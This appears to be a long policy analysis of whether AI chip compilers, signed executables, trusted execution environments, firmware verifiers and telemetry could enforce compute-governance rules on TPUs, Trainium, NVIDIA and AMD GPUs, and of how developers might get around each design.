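Energy use may be the hardest feature of a workload to disguise. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same number of tokens. But inference on three times as many tokens can use about as much energy as training, so a monitor that doesn't know the number of tokens can't tell the two apart by energy alone.

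The experiments were also small. The largest used eight GPUs and the average run lasted about three minutes, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs and several weeks. The study's training runs did not include reinforcement learning, which looks more like inference because the model spends much of its time generating text. The classifier would need new data for TPUs and Trainium, because their readings differ from those of Nvidia's GPUs.

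All the results depend on the readings being genuine. Cloud customers don't control the host system, so they would struggle to falsify readings that the provider takes there, but the hardware's owner could replace the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for protected readings, signed transmission and a monitor whose software the owner can't swap for a more lenient version.

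### What telemetry adds to a compile record

Telemetry records what happens after compilation, which the compiler can't observe. The simplest useful measurement is how long the chips were busy. Even at full speed, the 8,192 chips would need two weeks to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If trustworthy readings show that they were busy for only ten days in total, a regulator can conclude that the developer stayed below it, without examining any computation graphs. The same reasoning limits how much arithmetic a custom call can contain, since a kernel can't perform more than the chip's top speed allows in the time it runs.

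A compile record tightens that limit. If the record shows that a step takes 3.84 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and telemetry shows the chips repeating a pattern every 11.7 seconds for 35 days, the regulator can estimate the total compute with little error.

The two can also expose a false account of what ran. Kaufman and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how long parts of a program would take on older TPUs, and reported 95.5% accuracy in one of their two tests. A monitor could use a prediction like that to compare the expected time for a declared program with the actual time. If a step that should take 12 seconds takes 30, and power stays high throughout, the chips are probably doing something that isn't in the graph.

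The compile record, in turn, helps to explain alarms. Telemetry may suggest that a GPU is training, but it can't show whether the model has 400 billion weights or 400 million. More detailed measurements can greatly slow a job. Rahman and Tajdari cite another system, WAVE, that measures individual kernels and adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-day job would take 13 to 54 days.

### Which rules could a compiler check?

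A compiler could do fairly well at checking rules about what a program contains. It could reject forbidden operations or number formats, or any graph with a loop that has no fixed limit. It could also enforce limits on declared size, such as the number of weights in one program or the number of chips that run it together. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time, and developers can find out in advance whether a program will pass. The easiest way to get around them is to split the program, so they work best when splitting would make the workload much slower.

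A ban on training would be somewhat harder to check. The compiler could look for a backward pass and a weight update, which it would find in most training programs that nobody had tried to hide. A ban enforced this way would also stop some scientific work, and it could miss training inside a custom call.

A compiler is poorly suited to measuring total training compute. It can supply the FLOP per step, but the total also depends on the number of steps, how many programs belong to the same run, and whether the run continues one that began elsewhere. If the developer controls the source of those facts, the total is unreliable even though the FLOP per step is accurate.

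Compilers are least suited to enforcing rules about dangerous purposes. Executive Order 14110, while in force, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The 400-billion-weight model would pass the lower threshold after about 2,600 steps, in less than nine hours, and the higher one after almost a year. The training data would determine which threshold applied, but the compiler would receive the same graph in either case.

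## What would make a compiler's refusal binding?

A compiler's refusal is binding if no program can run on the chip without the compiler's approval. This requires a check when programs load onto the chip and a signing key that the user cannot access. Apple's Neural Engine has both under macOS, but no public evidence suggests that TPUs or Trainium have either.

Suppose a rule limits any single program to 100 billion weights, and a developer wants to train a model with 400 billion. The compiler adds up the weights in the graph and stops with an error. If the compiler runs on a machine that the developer administers, the developer can alter or replace it, go back to a version from before the rule, or load an executable that someone compiled elsewhere. All of these go around the check instead of fooling it, so a cleverer check would not help. (The developer could also split the model into smaller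 programs. Each piece would genuinely pass, and none of the designs below prevents that.)

### Design 1: a check in the local compiler

The vendor adds the rule to the next release of its compiler. The developer's graph stays on the developer's machine, where the compiler checks it and produces either an executable or an error. This design uses no key and requires no change to the chips, so Google or AWS could introduce it quickly.

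A compiler check that runs on the developer's own machine wouldn't reliably stop any of the three tiers of evader Ansari describes: commercial companies, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. Even companies, the weakest tier, could attack a system's logic, and Ansari expects them to mostly do so, for example by modifying poorly protected firmware. A compiler on the developer's machine is easier to modify than firmware.

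A local check would still prevent accidental violations. A company that deliberately patched the compiler would need engineers to do the work, and any of them could report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblower programmes as one of six separate layers of verification. A local check could therefore deter a company that fears prosecution, but probably not a government that is breaking a treaty.

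### Design 2: compilation on the vendor's machines

The developer sends the graph and the code of any hand-written kernels to a server that the vendor runs. The server checks and compiles the program. The developer has no copy of the compiler to alter, and the vendor decides which version runs.

Whether the refusal is binding depends on how the executable reaches the chip. If the server returns the executable as a file and the chip accepts any valid file, the developer can load a different one. If the vendor also controls the host, the vendor can load the executable itself and offer no way to upload machine code. Google's early remote service for TPUs seems to have worked this way.

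This design needs only servers for compiling and a host that the customer doesn't administer, with no new hardware or signing key. The nearest mechanism in Ansari's taxonomy is a cloud provider's power to deny access, which many providers already use.

The design fails when customers own the hosts, and it can't serve a site with no outside connection. Developers would also have to show the vendor their model's architecture and their kernels, which are trade secrets. An outage would stop anyone who needed to compile something new, so it would disrupt researchers who change their programs many times a day much more than a training run that compiles once and then runs for 35 days.

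### Design 3: signed executables

A signature lets the vendor give up control of the host without giving up control of what the chip runs. It would work like this:

1. The developer sends the program to the vendor's compilation service.
2. The service checks the program, compiles it and calculates a hash of the executable.
3. The service signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the vendor's own hardware.
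4. The developer receives the executable and its signature as ordinary files, and can store or copy them.
5. When the host tries to load the executable, a check recalculates the hash and tests the signature with the vendor's public key. If a single byte has changed, the load fails.

The public key can test signatures but not create them, so the vendor can put it on every chip.

If the check is in the host's loader, whoever administers the host can remove it. Firmware is a better place for it, because secure boot would reject an altered version. A circuit on the chip is even harder to alter, but it would take years to reach customers.

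A firmware update might be enough for some existing chips, if the firmware handles every load. Other chips would need a new design, but the added circuit would be small. Ansari describes a proposed off-switch that verifies signatures with about 40,000 transistors, while Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. Ansari thinks protection against physical attacks would require more transistors, but a circuit ten times larger would still take up almost no space.

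Petrie and Aarne describe a physical attack that disturbs the voltage at the moment the chip checks a signature, so that the check wrongly passes. Designers can make this harder by repeating the check and comparing the results.

A signature can also cover too little of a workload to enforce a limit on it. TPUs and Trainium can run a model one operation at a time. If the vendor signs an executable for a single matrix multiplication, the developer can run it as often as they like, in any order and on any data. A fairly small library of signed operations would be enough to train the 400-billion-weight model, and no single operation would break the limit. The vendor could sign only complete training steps, but that would rule out the eager modes that Google and AWS introduced to attract PyTorch users. If it signed anything smaller, the chip would have to track how the developer combines the signed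 programs.

### Design 4: a signing compiler in a protected environment

Some developers would refuse to send their programs to the vendor. The vendor could instead give them a compiler with the signing key inside, but a developer who administers the machine could copy the key and sign any program.

A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this. It is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the administrator cannot read or change. The hardware can attest to which software is running inside, so the vendor could release a signing key only to an environment shown to be running an approved compiler.

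Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, built a system that releases keys in this way, though its purpose is to protect a customer's AI programs and data from a cloud's administrators. The system checks the machine in three stages:

- As a virtual machine starts, the processor measures its firmware, and the firmware measures the operating system.
- The system checks the GPU's attestation and confirms that Nvidia hasn't revoked the GPU's certificates.
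- A module in the operating system calculates a hash of the AI application. A separate service releases the decryption keys only if that hash matches the customer's policy.

In a version of this adapted for governance, the vendor or a regulator would write the policy, the application would be the compiler, and the key would be a signing key. A modified compiler would have a different hash and so would receive no key. The developer's graph would stay on site, and the vendor would learn only that an approved compiler was running there.

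The chip would still have to reject unsigned code, as in design 3. Otherwise the developer could ignore the protected compiler and use another one.

Confidential computing can be slow, but the slowdown here should be minor because only the compiler has to be inside the protected environment, and it may run just once. When Schambach and colleagues ran a language model on an H200 GPU, the protected mode reduced throughput by between 35% and 63%, with the smallest loss on large batches. A reduction of that size would be a serious burden for a training run.

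The more serious problem is that the developer owns the machine and can attack it in private for months. Schambach and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the operating system and can probe memory, but they exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a certified component for protecting keys. It also cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology.

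A developer with one stolen key could sign any program. The vendor could limit the damage by giving each machine its own short-lived key and having chips accept keys only from machines at the same site.

### Old compilers, cached programs and offline sites

If the vendor signs an executable in March and a rule against it takes effect in June, the signature remains mathematically valid. The loader therefore needs some way to reject programs that the vendor once approved.

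One option is to have the loader check the compiler version recorded in each signed executable and reject any below a set minimum. Some devices already have similar rollback protection for firmware, which stores a version number in secure memory and rejects any firmware with a lower one. This approach is simple, but raising the minimum would force customers to recompile all programs built with older compiler versions, including harmless ones.

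The vendor could instead publish a list of revoked executables and keys. That affects only the programs on the list, but a loader that never receives the new list will keep accepting them.

Signatures could also expire. If they lasted 30 days, the developer would have to renew the signature once during a 35-day run. The chip would need a clock that its owner can't set back.

A licence could also limit the number of runs. One step of the 400-billion-weight model takes 3.84 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a licence for 250,000 steps would allow 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold. This would supply the step count that a compiler can't provide. The licence would have to name specific chips, or the developer could reuse it on others. Every loop in the program would also need a fixed limit.

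Keys also need to be replaceable. Ansari notes that the off-switch design permanently fixes its public keys in the chip. If a matching private key leaked, the vendor would need a second public key already on the chip and a way to retire the first.

Cached executables are much less of a problem once they carry signatures, because the loader can check the signature every time it loads a file, wherever the file came from. This matters because vendors are distributing more precompiled code. In September 2025, Microsoft's *DirectX Developer Blog* announced that its developer kit now supported a recently introduced feature that delivers precompiled graphics programs with a game's download, so players don't have to wait for their own computers to compile them.

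Offline sites can check signatures because checking requires only the public key. Petrie and Aarne point out that Nvidia already lets customers check a GPU's attestation without a network connection, using a local table of keys. But an offline site doesn't receive notice of revocations. If its licences lasted 90 days, a program could keep running for at most 90 days after being revoked, and someone would have to bring in new licences about four times a year.

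### How Microsoft's shader check was relaxed

For years, Microsoft required shaders for Windows to carry a compiler's mark. Shaders are GPU programs that mostly calculate what appears on the screen. Microsoft's compiler translates a shader into DXIL, an intermediate representation, and the GPU maker's driver turns that into machine code.

Before a shader reaches the driver, a validator checks that its DXIL follows the rules and, if it does, writes a hash into the file. Direct3D, the Windows software that passes shaders to the driver, recalculates the hash when a game loads the shader and rejects the file if the hashes don't match.

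Microsoft published the compiler's source code but kept the component that wrote the hash closed. Microsoft's *using the github dxcompiler dll* explains that developers could build a modified compiler, and the closed component made sure the compiled shaders were safe to give to a driver. Shaders without the hash worked in an experimental mode but failed on ordinary users' computers.

Microsoft called this "signing", but it used no private key. Microsoft's technical proposal *INF-0004* says that the hash came from a modified version of MD5, a public algorithm, and that the check relied on keeping the modifications secret. Direct3D had to compute the same hash on users' computers, where anyone could study the calculation. Outsiders worked it out and published it on GitHub, and *INF-0004* calls circumvention "commonplace".

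These developers mostly had ordinary reasons to avoid the validator. Some wanted to compile Windows shaders on Linux or a Mac, where Microsoft's tools worked badly or didn't exist. Others made software that translates shaders from other formats while a game runs, and the validator was too slow for that. Performance tools also had to rewrite shaders after compilation, which made the original hash invalid.

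Microsoft eventually agreed to publish the hash algorithm. Bieneman (2024) announced the decision in *Open Sourcing DXIL Validator Hash* and wrote that the hash "was never intended as a security feature". In January 2025, Microsoft's *Agility SDK 1.716.0-preview & 1.615-retail* (2025) introduced an official bypass. Developers can now put a reserved value in the hash field, and Direct3D then passes the shader to the driver without checking it.

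Companies outside Microsoft had worried that driver engineers would waste time on bugs caused by invalid shaders. Microsoft's debugging software therefore validates bypassed shaders by default, but it reports errors without blocking the shader.

A proper signature would have prevented the forgery, because studying Direct3D would have revealed only a public key, but people would still have had the same reasons to want a workaround. If a mandatory AI compiler were slow, unavailable on some systems or incompatible with performance tools, honest engineers would look for ways around it too. The few who were evading a rule would then be hard to pick out, and the vendor would be under commercial pressure to add a bypass.

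### Checking the code instead of the compiler

Linux has a system called eBPF that lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. Because a faulty program there could crash the machine or expose other users' data, Linux checks a program's instructions each time someone loads it. This check doesn't rely on the compiler, so users can compile eBPF programs with any compiler or write the instructions by hand.

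In Linux, the verifier does this. It follows the paths a program could take, one instruction at a time, and tracks what each value could be. Suppose a program reads one byte from a 64-byte block of memory, at a position it calculates while running. If the verifier can establish that the position is always between 0 and 63, it accepts the read. If it can't rule out 64, it rejects the program, even if the position would never be 64 in practice.

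The verifier must also establish that the program will finish. Early versions allowed no loops and no program longer than 4,096 instructions. Since 2019, Linux has accepted loops that the verifier can follow to the end, and the verifier can examine up to a million instructions for privileged users. Once a program passes, Linux usually translates it into machine code.

This strictness is inconvenient because the verifier rejects some safe programs that it can't prove safe, sometimes because a compiler has rearranged the code into a form it can't analyze. The verifier also has bugs. At a hacking contest in 2020, a researcher exploited an error in how it tracked a number's possible range and gained full control of an Ubuntu machine. Partly because of such flaws, most major Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs by default.

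But the verifier is much smaller than the compilers whose output it checks. Its main file has roughly 20,000 lines, whereas LLVM, the compiler project that most eBPF developers use, has millions. If LLVM produces a dangerous program by mistake, Linux is still safe as long as the verifier rejects it. The verifier also runs every time Linux loads an eBPF program, so unlike Microsoft's validator, it doesn't leave a mark in the file that someone could forge.

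An AI chip could have a verifier of this kind in its firmware. It couldn't be in ordinary host software, since the owner of a Linux machine can install a version of Linux without it. The verifier could count a program's FLOP from its matrix instructions and, like the eBPF verifier, reject loops without a fixed limit.

Developers could then use any compiler, and Anthropic could keep its hand-written kernels. An auditor would only have to examine one fairly small program instead of the 130 MiB library that contains Google's compiler. The verifier could also add up FLOP across launches, so splitting a workload into single operations would no longer hide its total on a given chip.

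I therefore expect a verifier to be easier to trust than a signing compiler for rules about total compute. It is less suited to rules about the kind of workload, because machine instructions no longer show which operations form a backward pass. The compiler could attach a summary for the verifier to check against the instructions, an approach called proof-carrying code. A training step may also contain far more instructions than an eBPF program, and each new chip generation could need a new verifier. Nobody seems to have built such a verifier for a data-centre AI chip.

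### Research on chips that refuse workloads

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls chips "compliance-locked" if they refuse to run workloads that break the rules. A chip could check each workload itself, or it could sign a record of what it has run for an outside body to review before renewing the chip's licence. Without a renewal, the chip would slow down.

Ansari describes one version in which a GPU with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. A 35-day training run would then take almost ten years. Intel has used a similar mechanism commercially, selling processors with features that customers unlock by paying for a licence.

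Compliance-locking would work even in a secret data centre, because the restriction is built into the chip. Signed executables have the same advantage. But inspectors would still have to find older chips that lack the lock and any factories making new chips without it.

Mistakes would also be expensive, since manufacturers often can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Whoever grants the licences could abuse that power. The study suggests a milder arrangement in which the developer's own chips issue the licences and the outside body can monitor requests but not veto them.

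Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist, "near-term" that only engineering work remains, and "requires R&D" that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. The lowest rating is "speculative". These are the ratings most relevant to a binding compiler:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers deny access to customers | Currently deployable |
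| Developers report training runs or obtain a licence for them | Currently deployable for reporting; requires R&D for enforcement by hardware |
| Chips attest to their state and need regular licence renewals | Near-term when built on existing commercial features; requires R&D against states |
| Protected environments attest to AI workloads | Requires R&D |
| A separate guarantee processor produces verifiable records | Requires R&D |
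| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |

The taxonomy doesn't include a signature check on executables. A vendor whose firmware already handles every load could probably add one in the near term, because it would extend the checks that secure boot performs on firmware. Making it withstand attacks by a state that owns the chips would still require R&D.

Ansari argues that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. For companies and other non-state groups, evasion only has to cost more than compliance. States can probably break into individual chips, but breaking into thousands would be impractical, so the aim is for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find.

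### Could separate hardware confirm what was loaded?

All four designs leave a regulator relying on the vendor's loader, firmware or chip. Petrie and Aarne propose an additional component, the interlock, which sits on the accelerator's data path. In its full form, the interlock is the only route by which data and instructions can reach the accelerator. It could compare each arriving executable with a list of approved hashes, record the result and block any executable not on the list, without relying on the host's software.

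The interlock could be part of the chip, a small chip beside it, part of its memory or a separate device. The closer it is to the processor, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, but only about 128 gigabytes per second over the link to the rest of the machine, through which executables normally arrive.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a promising place for enforcement because data-centre owners can replace it without changing the accelerator. But a network card handles traffic between machines, and the host may load an executable without using the network. The card would then have to read the accelerator's memory to find out what the host had loaded. Some hardware allows this, but it gives weaker assurance than controlling the only path for loading code onto the accelerator.

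An interlock receives machine code, which doesn't directly reveal which model the developer is training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that confirming a cluster ran only its declared code is an unsolved problem, even with a record of every kernel. One approach it suggests is to work out from the declared code what the kernels should contain, which may require a compiler that both sides trust.

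A vendor's compiler could help auditors even if it never refused a program. An auditor would recompile the developer's declared program and compare the hash of the result with the one the interlock recorded. If the hashes matched, the auditor would know which program had been loaded and could study its graph instead of its machine code. The compiler would have to produce an identical file each time from the same program and settings, and the auditor would need the version the developer used, even if it was years old.

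### The four designs against the four tests

| Design | Must every program pass through the compiler? | Can the compiler read what matters? | Is it out of the user's reach? | Does the system reject code from elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check in the local compiler | No | Partly: it can read the graph, but not the purpose or the number of runs | No | No |
| 2. Compilation on the vendor's machines | Only if the vendor also controls loading | Partly, as in design 1 | Yes | Only if the vendor also controls loading |
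| 3. Signed executables | Yes, while the check and the key are secure, but approved pieces can be recombined | Partly, although the loader could also count runs | Yes, if the vendor compiles and signs on its own machines | Yes, if the check is in protected firmware or the chip |
| 4. Signing compiler in a protected environment | Yes, if the chip requires its signature | Partly, as in design 3 | Yes, unless the owner breaks into the environment | Yes, with the same check as design 3 |

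## Could NVIDIA and AMD GPUs adopt the same model?

NVIDIA could probably make its compiler mandatory on future GPUs, because almost every AI program for its chips already depends on closed NVIDIA software to produce machine code. AMD would find it harder, since anyone can build a compiler for its GPUs from public source code. Neither company seems to require a signature on users' kernels today, and neither could easily add a binding check to GPUs it has already sold.

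### How code reaches an NVIDIA GPU

An NVIDIA GPU can compute C = A × B without the user compiling anything. PyTorch usually passes the multiplication to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of matrix routines, which contains machine code that NVIDIA compiled before releasing the library. One kernel in the library can handle matrices of many sizes, so NVIDIA can compile it without knowing the dimensions. The program supplies them, here 4,096 by 4,096, only when it starts the kernel. On a TPU, XLA would receive the shapes of both matrices before compiling.

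Programmers who need something the library lacks can write their own kernels, usually in CUDA (NVIDIA's extension of C++) or the Python-based Triton. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* describes how such a kernel becomes machine code. A compiler first turns the source code into PTX, a documented instruction set for a virtual processor. Outsiders can write compilers that produce PTX, as OpenAI did with Triton, and programmers can write it by hand. A closed NVIDIA program called `ptxas` then turns the PTX into machine code for a particular generation of GPU, stored in NVIDIA's executable format, cubin.

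Developers can run `ptxas` in advance and distribute cubins, which the driver loads directly. They can also distribute PTX, which the driver compiles when the program needs it. Many applications contain both, so an application from 2018 can run on a Blackwell GPU from 2025. An application can also use NVIDIA's *PTX Compiler APIs* to compile PTX itself and cache the results.

PTX reveals less about a workload than an HLO graph does. A PTX kernel describes what a single thread does, and a GPU runs thousands of threads at once. If each group of threads calculates a 128 × 128 block of the output matrix C, a 4,096-wide product needs 1,024 groups, but the host supplies that number only at launch. A check in the compiler could recognise the matrix instructions but couldn't tell this product from one ten times as wide. Counting FLOP would therefore also require information from the launch.

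### Can outsiders write NVIDIA machine code?

NVIDIA publishes a tool that turns machine code into readable instructions, but it offers no public assembler to do the reverse for its recent data-centre GPUs. Outsiders have written their own assemblers for several GPU generations. *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with $\mathbb{F}_2$ Linear Algebra* (Gai, 2026) describes one, F2Asm, that covers Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin.

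F2Asm learns NVIDIA's encoding from examples that pair a readable instruction with its 128 bits. Gai treats every output bit as the XOR of a fixed set of input bits, so it is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Suppose the examples include the same instruction with registers 0, 1 and 2. XORing the three encodings gives the encoding for register 3, even if no example contained it. This works because 3 in binary combines the bits of 1 and 2, and XORing three copies of the instruction's constant part leaves one copy. If F2Asm can't derive an instruction from its examples, it reports an error.

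Gai trained F2Asm on 3,225 cubins from published software, and it rebuilt all 3.4 billion bytes of their machine code exactly. This result somewhat overstates how well F2Asm handles new code, since it was tested on the files it had learned from. Other software for Rubin contained 17,159 cases that it couldn't encode at first, but 1,504 more examples were enough to cover them. One independent researcher did this work, which suggests that keeping an encoding unpublished gives limited protection.

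An assembler can't replace a compiler, because someone still has to choose and order the instructions. But NVK, an open-source graphics driver for Linux, has a compiler that produces NVIDIA machine code without NVIDIA's tools. That compiler is built for graphics and would need a lot of work before anyone could train a large model with it. In practice, AI work on NVIDIA GPUs still requires NVIDIA's compiler, though the requirement is weaker than Google's.

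People who rewrite NVIDIA's machine code mostly do so for speed. *CuAsmRL* (He and Yoneki, 2025) trains an AI agent to improve kernels that NVIDIA's compiler has already optimised. The agent swaps neighbouring instructions, runs the new version on the GPU and earns a reward if it is faster. The gain often comes from starting a slow memory read earlier, so that arithmetic can continue during the read. On language-model kernels for Ampere, NVIDIA's 2020 GPU generation, the average speedup was 9% and the maximum was 26%.

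In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepGEMM, a matrix library that edited compiled code for Hopper GPUs in a similar way, and reported performance gains of more than 10% in some cases. DeepSeek later dropped the edit because NVIDIA's own compiler had begun doing the same. So the advantage of editing compiled code can be temporary, although a developer in the middle of an expensive training run may not want to wait for NVIDIA to update its compiler.

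### Does an NVIDIA GPU check where a kernel came from?

NVIDIA's documentation describes no signature check on users' kernels. The *Module Management* section of the CUDA 12.4 manual lists the functions that load a kernel through the driver. They accept cubins and PTX, including handwritten PTX. None of the functions takes a signature as an input, and the listed errors don't include a failed signature check.

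NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* warns that "manual editing or generating binary code for NVIDIA GPUs is not supported". NVIDIA doesn't promise compatibility for edited files, but its GPUs can still run them. On Ampere GPUs, He and Yoneki's agent repeatedly ran edited cubins, and DeepSeek's library did the same on Hopper. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at NVIDIA, write in *WarpGuard* that the GPU runtime "performs no verification that the dispatched kernel image matches the intended kernel". This evidence is better than any for TPUs or Trainium, for which nobody outside the companies that make them seems to have published such a test.

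NVIDIA GPUs check signatures on firmware but not on the code that users run. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a security processor on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs starts from code fixed in the chip and verifies a signature on the next piece of firmware, which then authenticates and loads the main firmware. Ampere GPUs have an older version of this chain, which the same documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes. NVIDIA therefore has keys, signing procedures and a place on the chip to check signatures.

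Extending the check to kernels and making it binding would probably require new hardware as well as a new firmware step. Ordinary processors can mark parts of memory as data that must never run as code. NVIDIA's GPUs lack this feature, as Lindenmeier and colleagues point out, so a check when a kernel loads can't guarantee what the GPU runs afterwards.

The Linux documentation is for Nova, a driver that Linux developers are building for NVIDIA GPUs. If NVIDIA put a compulsory compiler in its own driver but nothing in the firmware or chip to enforce its use, an owner might eventually be able to avoid it by using a different driver.

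### What CUDA Tile changes

In December 2025, NVIDIA introduced CUDA Tile, which could make the code its compiler receives more readable. Programmers describe operations on tiles, which are blocks of an array, and the compiler divides the work among threads. To multiply matrices A and B, a kernel might load a 128 × 128 tile of each, multiply them, add the result to a running total and move on to the next pair.

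The compiler receives this in Tile IR, a virtual instruction set that NVIDIA compares to PTX. In Tile IR, multiplying two tiles is a single operation with stated sizes and takes about 4.2 million FLOP, whereas in PTX the same step is a long series of loads and matrix instructions for individual threads. Matrix multiplication would therefore be easier to detect in Tile IR. However, a check would still receive one kernel at a time, without the graph that shows how kernels fit together, and loop limits and the number of tile blocks may not be known until the program runs.

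CUDA Tile is optional. NVIDIA's *Focus on Your Algorithm* says that programmers don't have to choose between CUDA Tile and the older way of writing kernels. The slides in *Intro to CUDA Tile* (2026) show both kinds of kernel in the same workflow.

Most published uses of CUDA Tile in 2026 are examples and tests. NVIDIA's *TileGym*, a collection of tile kernels, includes versions of the language models Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V2, and NVIDIA's *cuTile Kernels* explains how to run language-model inference with them. In *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs*, Yadav, Zhao and Kumar (2026) tested matrix multiplication, attention and language-model inference in what they call the first independent evaluation. No frontier developer seems to have said that it trains models with CUDA Tile.

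Widely used programs still depend largely on other kernels. PyTorch's *Portable vLLM Model Inference Kernels in Helion* says vLLM relies on custom kernels and libraries such as DeepGEMM. This could change without much rewriting, because NVIDIA is working on a way to compile Triton kernels through CUDA Tile instead of PTX. If that became the default, NVIDIA's compiler would receive many existing kernels in the more readable form.

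### Why AMD is the hard case

AMD's compiler backend is part of the open-source project LLVM. AMD also publishes manuals that document its data-centre GPUs' instructions and how to encode them. Triton can compile a kernel to AMD machine code through LLVM, without a closed-source equivalent of `ptxas`.

If AMD added a workload check to this compiler, users could delete the check and build their own copy. AMD could stop publishing its improvements, but the existing code and the manuals for chips already on sale would remain available. For a new generation of chips, AMD could keep both the compiler and the instruction set secret. Even then, the requirement to use AMD's compiler would be only a practical one, and outsiders with long experience of AMD's earlier chips might remove it fairly quickly.

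AMD's Linux driver is open source too, so a check there would be no harder to remove. To make one compiler mandatory on GPUs that customers own, AMD would have to put the check in its signed firmware or in the chip. But as on NVIDIA's GPUs, user software can place machine code in the GPU's memory and give the chip its address, so a kernel can start without the firmware examining it. AMD would have to change that, probably with new hardware.

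AMD's openness would help with a different kind of control, a load-time verifier like the one Linux uses for eBPF programs. Anyone could use AMD's manuals to write or audit such a verifier. Honeycomb, a 2023 research system, already secures GPU programs by validating their code statically, although it doesn't count FLOP or look for AI training.

### Three routes to a mandatory compiler

A GPU vendor could accept programs only as IR and compile them in its driver, or it could accept only machine code that it has signed. It could also apply either rule only to rented GPUs.

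| What would happen to... | Accept only IR | Accept only signed machine code | Apply the rule only to rented GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned machine code | It stops working | It works if the vendor signs it | It works only on GPUs outside the rule |
| Kernels generated while a program runs | They work if the program generates IR | Each new kernel needs a signature | They depend on which rule the cloud applies |
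| Debugging | Tools that insert machine instructions stop working | Those tools need a special mode | Developers can debug on their own GPUs |
| Existing software | It fails if it contains no IR | It fails until the vendor signs it | It keeps working elsewhere |
| GPUs already sold | Owners can keep an old driver | Most would escape a binding check | The rule covers those in participating clouds |

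**Accepting only IR** would be the quickest change for NVIDIA, because its driver already has a setting that does something similar. Users can set `CUDA_FORCE_PTX_JIT` to make the driver ignore an application's cubins and compile its PTX instead. Kernels without PTX then fail to load. NVIDIA could make this behaviour permanent in a future driver and add a workload check to the compiler.

Programs would take longer to start, at least the first time, but the driver can save the compiled code for later runs. Triton kernels would keep working because Triton already produces PTX. The faster kernels from He and Yoneki would stop working, and users would lose whatever speed the edits had gained. NVIDIA would also have to distribute its own libraries as PTX or exempt them from the rule. An exemption would require a reliable way to identify NVIDIA's files, which brings back the need for signatures.

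Starting with Blackwell, NVIDIA's driver can adapt a cubin (compiled machine code) built for one GPU to run on another GPU in the same family, a step NVIDIA calls finalization. The driver skips this step when the cubin already matches the GPU, so finalization doesn't let NVIDIA inspect every kernel. But newer cubins come in a format that NVIDIA's software can rework, and NVIDIA could extend the step to all of them.

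AMD would first have to choose an IR and persuade developers to distribute their programs in it. Then it would have to block the direct route to machine code, which its open driver can't do on its own.

**Accepting only signed machine code** would make outsiders' assemblers useless without the vendor's key, if the chip could enforce the rule. It would also be much more disruptive, because existing code would need signatures. The 3,225 cubins in Gai's study, a small sample of the software in use, contain about 150,000 separate sections of machine code. NVIDIA could sign its own libraries in bulk, but companies running old programs from defunct suppliers would need someone to submit them for signing.

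Kernels that a program generates while it runs would be a constant problem. Triton users often compile many versions of a kernel, time each one and keep the fastest. If a developer tried 2,000 versions and each signature took half a second, signing alone would take about 17 minutes. A local signing compiler would shorten the wait but put the signing key on the customer's premises. The agent built by He and Yoneki would need a signature for every rearrangement of machine code it tried, and the vendor would have to decide whether to sign code that its compiler didn't produce.

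Debugging would suffer similarly. Lindenmeier and colleagues use NVBit to trace what a kernel does. NVBit inserts extra instructions into GPU programs as they run, which would invalidate a signature. A developer mode could turn the check off, but then the vendor would have to stop people from training frontier models in that mode. NVIDIA's finalization step would also cause trouble because the code that runs may differ from the code the compiler signed.

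A firmware check would at least be fairly easy to confirm remotely. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an NVIDIA GPU combines a secret in the chip with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. A GPU with altered firmware would derive a different key. The remaining obstacle is that GPUs would need hardware that can separate approved code from everything else in memory, and those sold before it existed would stay in use for years.

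**Applying the rule only to rented GPUs** avoids most of these problems because the cloud provider controls the physical machine. The provider could start with GPUs already in its data centres, including AMD's. But customers who rent a whole GPU server usually administer its operating system and driver, so the provider would have to take back control of both. It could accept complete jobs to run instead of renting out machines, or run the compiler and loader on a host that customers can't change, as Google did with its early TPU service.

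Customers might then object that the provider can read their programs, which confidential computing is meant to prevent. Customers with enough money could also avoid the rule by buying GPUs or renting them from a provider that doesn't apply it. Those customers include the developers and governments that frontier training rules are mostly meant to cover.

### How NVIDIA's limit on Ethereum mining fared

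NVIDIA has tried to restrict a type of workload before. During the cryptocurrency boom of 2021, Ethereum miners bought so many gaming GPUs that gamers struggled to find any. In February, NVIDIA announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. NVIDIA said the driver, the card's firmware and the chip worked together to protect the limit. In May it extended the limit to newly made versions of several other cards, and it sold separate cards to miners.

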